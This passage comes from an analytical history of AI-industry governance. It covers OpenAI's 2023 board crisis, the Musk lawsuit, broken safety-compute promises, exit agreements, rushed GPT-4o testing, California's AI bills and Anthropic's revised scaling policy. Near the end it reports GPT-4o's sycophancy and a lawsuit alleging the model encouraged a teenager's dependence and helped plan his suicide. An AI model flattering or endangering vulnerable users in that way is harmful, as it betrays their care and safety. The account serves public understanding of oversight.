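Fortune (2024) reports that Altman berated her for the paper. Sutskever also disliked it, and testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and that at one point he had supported removing her from the board. At an ordinary company, most people would probably agree with him, since a director had praised a competitor in print, but whether it was inappropriate is less clear at a nonprofit whose directors were there to put the public's interest ahead of the company's.

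The other directors objected to what they say Altman did next, which, according to Toner, was to start lying to board members to push her out. McCauley's testimony about the false claim made in her name fits that account. Toner's seat mattered because if an ally of Altman had replaced her, the other three directors opposing him could only have tied a vote.

### Candour, safety, speed or rivalry

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", according to Fortune (2026). She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Shear wrote while he was briefly chief executive that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Lightcap's message to staff gave a similar account. Because the three were on different sides of the dispute, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the board was not trying to stop a particular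 model.

Reuters reported in November 2023 that some researchers had warned the board about a discovery called Q*, reportedly a system that could solve school-level mathematics. In podcast remarks covered by Fortune (2024), Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors.

Safety still mattered to the decision, because several of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety procedures. The directors were part-time and could not test a model themselves, so they depended on the chief executive to tell them whether anyone else had. McCauley testified that the board had little confidence in the information it was getting, at a time when the stakes for safety were about to rise. According to a Reuters report on 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything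 a human can).

The evidence that commercial speed caused the removal is more indirect. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Murati wrote to Altman about "constant panic" and changing priorities. She also recorded that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman didn't think it mattered how the company reached it. But she testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Haste probably worsened the disorder and gave people more reason to skip procedures. No director has testified that the board dismissed Altman to slow the company down.

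Personal conflict contributed. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and Sutskever complained in the memo that Altman had told him and another research leader, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. But Sutskever had wanted Altman gone since long before then, so the demotion can explain when he acted better than why. In the memo he also faulted Altman for his handling of a dispute from before Anthropic's founders left, when Dario Amodei demanded to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Altman neither accepted nor rejected the demand, and Sutskever thought he should have refused outright.

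The best-supported explanation for the removal is that Altman was not candid with the board, and safety was one of the main reasons the directors cared about this. The evidence that he repeatedly made evasive or misleading statements is good, because it comes from several people with different interests. It doesn't settle whether the board was justified in dismissing him without a proper inquiry. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

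### How the directors lost

The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, and nobody overruled them. They agreed to his return because the staff were ready to leave.

Many employees had a direct financial interest in Altman's return. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his removal put the sale in doubt. Staff also had reason to fear for the company's survival, so money may not have been their main motive. The 97% who signed the letter may also overstate how many people actively wanted Altman back, because refusing is awkward once most of a team has signed. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him.

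Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could go without losing their salaries, their colleagues or the computing power they needed. Hirschman argued that voice carries more weight when people can plausibly leave, and this was an unusually clear example. The offer also undermined the directors' purpose, since if they held out, the nonprofit would control an almost empty company while Altman continued the same research at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's authority.

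Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that letting this happen would betray its mission. Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. A charity meant to benefit humanity can coherently take that view, but only if closing the company would stop the dangerous work. After Microsoft's offer, closing it would not have stopped that work. Sutskever said he could imagine an extreme situation in which Toner would be right, but that this was not one.

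The board also never gave the staff an example of what Altman had done. On Sunday it repeated that his lack of transparency had undermined its supervision, but didn't say how. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Murati was best placed to answer. Toner said that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could legitimise its decision, and that Murati could have done this herself by telling her team what she had told the directors. Toner complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board's process was neither trustworthy nor transparent.

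Someone can report a manager's faults without wanting the board to fire him overnight, so their positions are less contradictory than they look. But hundreds of employees signed a letter below her name without knowing how much of the case against Altman had come from her. Secrecy let the directors act before Altman could stop them, but it also left them with no allies ready among the staff. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

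In Zald and Berger's terms, Altman's removal was a coup that a mass movement reversed, although the staff mobilised to bring their boss back rather than oppose him.

### The outside review and the new board

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the company's summary, the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. Altman returned to the board, which also added three new directors from outside the company.

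That conclusion is compatible with most of what Toner alleged, since a board can lose trust in a chief executive because he misled it, and his conduct can be poor without requiring dismissal. OpenAI did not publish a full report. *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the investigating firm had produced no written report, and that people involved disagreed about who had received oral briefings. Zilis told the court that the failure to tell the public what had happened worried her most about the episode. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but said he was too far removed by then to judge the investigation itself.

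Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. Safety staff had further reasons for concern in 2024, when prominent researchers resigned and OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements became public.

### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, first sued in February 2024. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men, undo the for-profit structure and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI replied that his donations had no conditions, that he had supported a for-profit arm himself, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI.

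Musk's lawyers used the removal in the case as evidence that the nonprofit no longer controlled the business. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive who withheld reliable information or bypassed a safety review. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinion on facts the lawyers asked him to assume.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision was Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's. She agreed with the jurors and dismissed the case. In effect, the jurors thought Musk had known of the conduct he complained about more than three years before he sued.

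The jury decided only the question of timing. It did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and it was not asked whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, it also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped in a breach, or rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk's attempts to poach its staff should count against him. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

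## 2024–2025: employees speak publicly and company promises are tested

In July 2023, four months before its board removed Sam Altman, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than humans. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), led the team. They planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one and then use it on the problem at enormous scale, which would take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" for this work over four years, a safety commitment that outsiders could, in principle, check.

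By the end of May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had broken up the team.

### The 20% promise

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. It got an ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually refused. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also took part in those decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a lack of computing power held up its more ambitious ideas.

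According to one of the six, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. Suppose OpenAI had capacity C in the first year and doubled it every year. Over four years it would have C + 2C + 4C + 8C = 15C to use, and the team would get:

20% of C each year: 4 × 0.2C = 0.8C, or 5.3% of the total

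5% of C each year: 4 × 0.05C = 0.2C, or 1.3% of the total

Anyone who took the promise to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing would have overestimated it by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 15 in the second. If the company could postpone most of the promised computing until the final year, nobody could show before July 2027 that it had broken the promise.

In a 2024 letter, Brian Schatz and four other US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the commitment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, answered that it would, over several years. Kwon said the computing power had always been meant for safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing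 power for aligning superintelligence, a much narrower goal than safety in general, and had called the new team its main research bet. OpenAI probably broke the promise as most people understood it, though the wording was loose enough for the company to deny this.

Leike gave his reasons in a series of public posts. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Most of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage got worse after Altman's removal and return, while one said it had existed from the beginning. Sutskever never came back to work after those events, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. If that account is right, the published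 promise did little for the team without a powerful person to press for it.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they wanted rigorous testing of the models then under development and less reliance on theory about future ones. OpenAI moved the team's roughly 25 members into its wider research division. That could help, since researchers who work beside the people building a model can influence it earlier. But Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

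Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left by August 2024, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Schulman and Leike both joined Anthropic. Late in the year, OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Rosie Campbell, a team member, left because she saw no other job at OpenAI where she could do the work she wanted. She testified in 2026 that the company would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

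Some of the most worried staff had again left, as Hirschman's theory would predict, but they could lose a great deal by explaining why in public.

### Exit agreements

OpenAI pays employees partly in equity, a share in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. People who left had to sign a release containing a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, and they could not reveal that the promise existed. Willison quotes Kelsey Piper's report for Vox that anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars.

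Few outsiders knew about these terms until Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later described Microsoft's test in India, said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox published the terms on 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation.

Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the provision and said he hadn't known about it, as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then obtained company documents signed by him and other senior executives. Gizmodo takes them as a sign that Altman did know, but he could have signed a long legal document without reading every clause, so the signature alone does not prove that he lied. The timing of the company's correction is harder to excuse, because OpenAI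 said executives had noticed the problem in February, yet Vox had an exit document with the old terms from 29 April, signed by Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

OpenAI's lawyers gave at least one departing employee seven days to sign, although the original contract allowed 60, and discouraged the employee from consulting a lawyer. When people objected to the threat to cancel their equity, the company could also threaten to exclude them from share sales. Because OpenAI was private, shareholders normally had to wait for a sale that it organised before they could sell.

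On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit documents and released people from existing bans, except where the ban was mutual, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says this released "a majority" of past employees. In July the five senators asked whether OpenAI would also promise not to exclude critics from share sales. The company did not answer that question and repeated that it did not cancel equity.

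In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements had illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) took up their complaint in a letter to Altman, expressing concern that the agreements were stifling disclosures that federal law protects.

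That summer Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also banned criticism of the company, and said it was removing the clauses. Anthropic had used them more narrowly than OpenAI, but they were awkward for a company that presented itself as more careful.

Because of these contracts, former employees who had seen Altman mislead colleagues would have risked a fortune by saying so during the five days in November 2023 when it could have affected the outcome. Few outsiders would have known why they were silent.

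### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments did not supervise them effectively. Laws to protect whistleblowers mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking any law. They asked companies to commit to the following:

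1. Make no agreements that ban criticism about risks, and don't punish critics through their vested equity.
2. Provide a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including public criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

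Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and four of them still worked there. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all former employees, signed by name, while the other six stayed anonymous. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Nanda was the only person to sign by name while employed by one of the companies, which suggests that employees feared retaliation, though anonymity also makes it hard to know how senior or well informed the anonymous signatories were. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

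The fourth request was the most contentious. The signatories accepted that once an anonymous process like the one in their second request existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to take concerns to the public. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that confidential details of frontier models could be dangerous, and that the letter left too much to each employee's judgement. His objection is reasonable for technical secrets, such as how to remove a safeguard, but applies less to an employee who reveals that a company skipped a test.

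OpenAI responded that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. A week earlier, it had also announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors, VentureBeat reported. The signatories wanted ways to raise concerns outside the company as well, because those concerns often involved its leaders.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handled speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the first major test of the company's Preparedness Framework, which then allowed release only if a model's risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. Three people familiar with the work told *The Washington Post* that safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the launch date, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Managers had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

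Testers finished the catastrophic-risk evaluations in one week. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, confirmed this and said the time had been "squeezed" but was enough to complete the work. He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed on a fallback with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results.

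OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work and would allow more time in future. The preparedness team member said they told one another afterwards not to do it that way again.

The fallback plan is good evidence that OpenAI had not decided to ignore the results. However, the launch date was fixed, and the plan would have changed only which version went out. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and it did. They were upset because leaders had treated the tests as a formality. At NASA in 1986, engineers who wanted a delay had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, and OpenAI's testers had only a week to do something similar. A week may be enough for a model without dangerous abilities, but nobody can be sure of that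 until the tests are over.

OpenAI summarized the results at launch and published them in full in the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, 87 days after the public began using the model.

### California's first attempt at a law

The companies had promised safety tests voluntarily, and California's legislators tried twice to make parts of those promises compulsory. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The legislature passed the first, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

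| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Before release | A safety plan, and no release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A published safety framework from large developers, and a transparency report by the time of release |
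| Afterwards | Yearly outside audits, ability to shut the model down, incident reports within 72 hours | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million for each violation |

Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $500 million on training compute could have faced a $50 million penalty for a first violation that caused harm. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

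OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Kwon wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should regulate the risks instead. Meta and other supporters of open weights feared that developers would be liable for what others did with models they had published. Anthropic first asked for changes so that the state would punish companies whose negligence caused a disaster, rather than direct their safety work beforehand. After Wiener made many of the changes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, supported it.

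Staff did not always agree with their employers. Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to legislators that Altman had often called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign the bill. The signatories were a small minority of those companies' staff, though people who disagreed with them had little reason to organise a letter of their own.

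In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and would apply strict standards to even basic tasks performed by a large model.

Newsom's objection to a size threshold can't fully explain his veto, because SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 dropped the audits, the heavier fines and the requirement that developers withhold an unreasonably dangerous model. It also followed the advice of an expert group Newsom had set up after the veto, which recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Industry lobbying may have influenced him as much as the reasons he gave, but the public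 evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

Companies fought SB 53 less. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they had already agreed to federal or European rules. After he signed the bill, both OpenAI and Meta spoke favourably of it.

### Protection for people who report risks

SB 53 meets some of the demands in the "Right to Warn" letter. From January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These reports are protected even if no law was broken, which closes the gap the signatories had complained about. Employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself. Contracts may not prevent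 either kind of report.

The protection applies to reports made to California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and tell their directors about reports every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

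These rules have two large gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents, so a product engineer who happened to notice a problem would have to rely on other laws. SB 1047 would have covered a wider group, including some contractors. SB 53 also gives no protection to people who go to journalists, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's exit agreements and the GPT-4o tests.

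### Shorter tests and late system cards

OpenAI had promised to allow more time for testing, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, where they had once had months. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had less than a week. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time on tests that researchers have already designed, but it is less help in finding new kinds of danger, which people may notice only after weeks of working with a model.

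Outsiders could judge the tests only if companies published the results, and several published them late.

| Model | Launch | System card or equivalent | What the company or an adviser said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | The first release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

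All three companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, eight days after GPT-4o's launch. The signatories, initially sixteen companies, promised to assess risks before deploying a model, publish a safety framework and set limits on the risks they would tolerate. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep within those limits. They also promised to be open with the public about how they were doing this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

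In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking these commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, had organised the letter and protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

The Seoul text set no deadline for system cards, so it is hard to prove that Google strictly breached it. The accusation that Google went against the text's purpose is stronger, because millions of people could use Gemini before anyone outside the company could read about its risks. Google's "experimental" label, which it had also used for Bard in 2023, meant little to those users. Researchers at competing companies complained too. When Grok 4 came out, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for failing to publish its safety results.

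Companies adopted similar promises and then differed in what they did. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict much of this, but the promises also gave critics a standard to cite, and California wrote a small part of that standard into law by requiring transparency reports in SB 53.

### Former employees and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would receive shares in the business but would no longer control it. That control had failed in practice during the 2023 boardroom fight, but it was still the legal basis for putting OpenAI's mission ahead of profit.

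In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Campbell, Hilton, Kokotajlo and Saunders, asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They said OpenAI's leaders had cited the nonprofit's control of the company when recruiting them and had told staff that this control was essential to the mission. Without it, they argued, the company would have an incentive to cut corners on safety. About ten days later, a group including former employees, Hinton and Russell asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring plan. Those officials supervise charities and companies in the two states, so they had the power to block it.

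On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Board chair Bret Taylor said the board had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The former employees lacked the attorneys general's authority, but unlike outside critics, they could tell officials first-hand what OpenAI had promised its staff.

In June two watchdog groups questioned OpenAI's leadership and its commitment to safety in "The OpenAI Files", a collection of legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). OpenAI also sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, which Encode supported. Kwon replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and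 that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode. Achiam, who had criticised the "Right to Warn" letter, by then led OpenAI's work on its mission. He wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft got about 27%. The attorneys general also secured a term keeping the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit, with authority to stop a release.

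The critics preserved the nonprofit's control of OpenAI but failed to preserve the cap on investors' profits. Under the original structure, any profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit was also unlikely to challenge the company often, because nearly the same people sat on both boards.

### Hunger strikes and a call for prohibition

Some campaigners thought better reports and boards would not be enough. In early September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, calling on the company to leave the race towards superintelligence. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, Sheremet after 16 days, and Reichstadter after a month. Neither company made the commitment the strikers wanted.

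Trazzi had asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to state publicly that it would stop releasing frontier models if the other major developers did the same. In the earlier payoff example, a company risks little by making such a statement, because it would not have to slow down alone, and the statement could make rivals more confident that a joint pause would hold. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. His answer was not a commitment, and nobody has shown that the strikes influenced it.

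The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes as AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban should stay in place until two conditions are met:

- Scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and controllably.
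- The public strongly supports building it.

More than 2,000 people had signed the statement when it launched, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. They included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. The total soon passed 50,000. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also cites a poll, released with the statement, in which about two in three American adults said nobody should create superintelligence at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

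Unlike the 2023 letter, the new statement gave no date or rough capability limit that companies could be seen to ignore. Critics including Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump White House, complained that it did not explain how to carry out a ban or address how hard that would be. The blogger Scott Alexander defended it, arguing that agreement on a goal can motivate people to work out the details.

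Alexander's argument is reasonable for a first step, but the conditions need more detail. The statement does not specify who would measure scientific agreement, or whether one country's public could approve a technology that would affect every other country. It also does not define when a large training run becomes an attempt to build superintelligence. Still, the public approval condition went beyond the pause letter's demand for evidence of safety, because the statement's signatories wanted people to be able to refuse even a safe superintelligence.

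### Users bring back GPT-4o

Users protested when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Willison called this a "surprise deprecation", meaning the company had retired the model without warning. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o. Others missed its warm style, and some described losing a friend or a partner. Altman held a question-and-answer session on Reddit the next day, and users filled it with requests to restore the model.

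Altman agreed within about a day to let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again, and later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. In years of raising objections, safety staff had rarely changed a release decision that quickly. Subscribers could cancel at once, and OpenAI could restore the model cheaply because it still had the weights and was still serving GPT-4o to software developers. Restoring it also did not delay GPT-5.

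The warmth that users wanted back may also have been part of what made GPT-4o dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update to the model because it made GPT-4o flatter people and agree with them too readily. On 26 August, less than three weeks after the protest, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that spring, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's dependence on it and helped him plan his death, and they cited the compressed week of testing in 2024 as evidence of negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility.

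OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Many of those users protested again, but the company did not bring it back.

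## January to July 2026: restricted releases and government intervention

On 24 February 2026, eleven days after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for the second time, Anthropic dropped its voluntary promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic's model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without help. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely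 to steal them. It could deploy the model only after experts had tried and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe.

Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, even in the middle of a run. It designed the tests to give a warning when a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. A model that passed that point just after one test could grow almost fourfold before the next, and would still be below the dangerous level by a factor of at least 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

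| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would hold back | Whenever its models outgrew its safeguards | The same | If it clearly led the field, or if all its close rivals had strong safeguards |
| If a rival was careless | It might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state close to causing a catastrophe | It might lower its safeguards if the rival was passing a danger threshold without equivalent ones | No promise to delay |
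| Safeguards for later models | Anthropic would define them before it needed them | The same, in a more flexible form | Recommendations for the whole industry, plus public goals that do not bind the company |

Anthropic's 2026 policy does not commit the company to a delay in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In 2023, Anthropic had rejected the reasoning behind this change, writing in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

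### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic said in its announcement that the tests had not given clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial showed that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly, that Washington had come to care more about growth and competition, and that one company might be unable to build the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND says its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

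An executive told *Time* that making such commitments alone made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop, possibly for years, if it found that a model had crossed the next threshold. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements. This is the best argument for the change, because a strict promise does little good if it distorts the tests that trigger it. But Anthropic could have dealt with the pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

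In the policy Karnofsky wrote, Anthropic calls the race a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone lets the least careful developers set the pace. Karnofsky himself doubts that the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause purely as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals will rarely apply, because it depends on every close rival being careful.

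### Whether Anthropic broke its word

In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another commenter said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and one commenter complained that hardly anyone had mentioned the money at stake.

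Part of the argument was about Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier scolded a critic for doubting that the policy said when the company would pause. Hubinger said he had meant only that the conditions for pausing were clear, not that Anthropic could never change them. Habryka answered that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

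Even so, Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with dropping it, but he wanted Anthropic held accountable for having made the promise. The blogger thezvi took a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and credited the company with admitting the change before it had to break the old rules. The post also quotes Ruben Bloom, who said Anthropic staff told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. After the company did push it, Bloom said, staff pointed to the scaling policy.

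The critics are right about the 2023 text, in which Anthropic committed in writing to pause, with an exception only for an emergency. From October 2024 the policy contained a much wider exception, so anyone who relied on it after that had some warning. However, Anthropic did little to correct the impression that it was still bound to pause.

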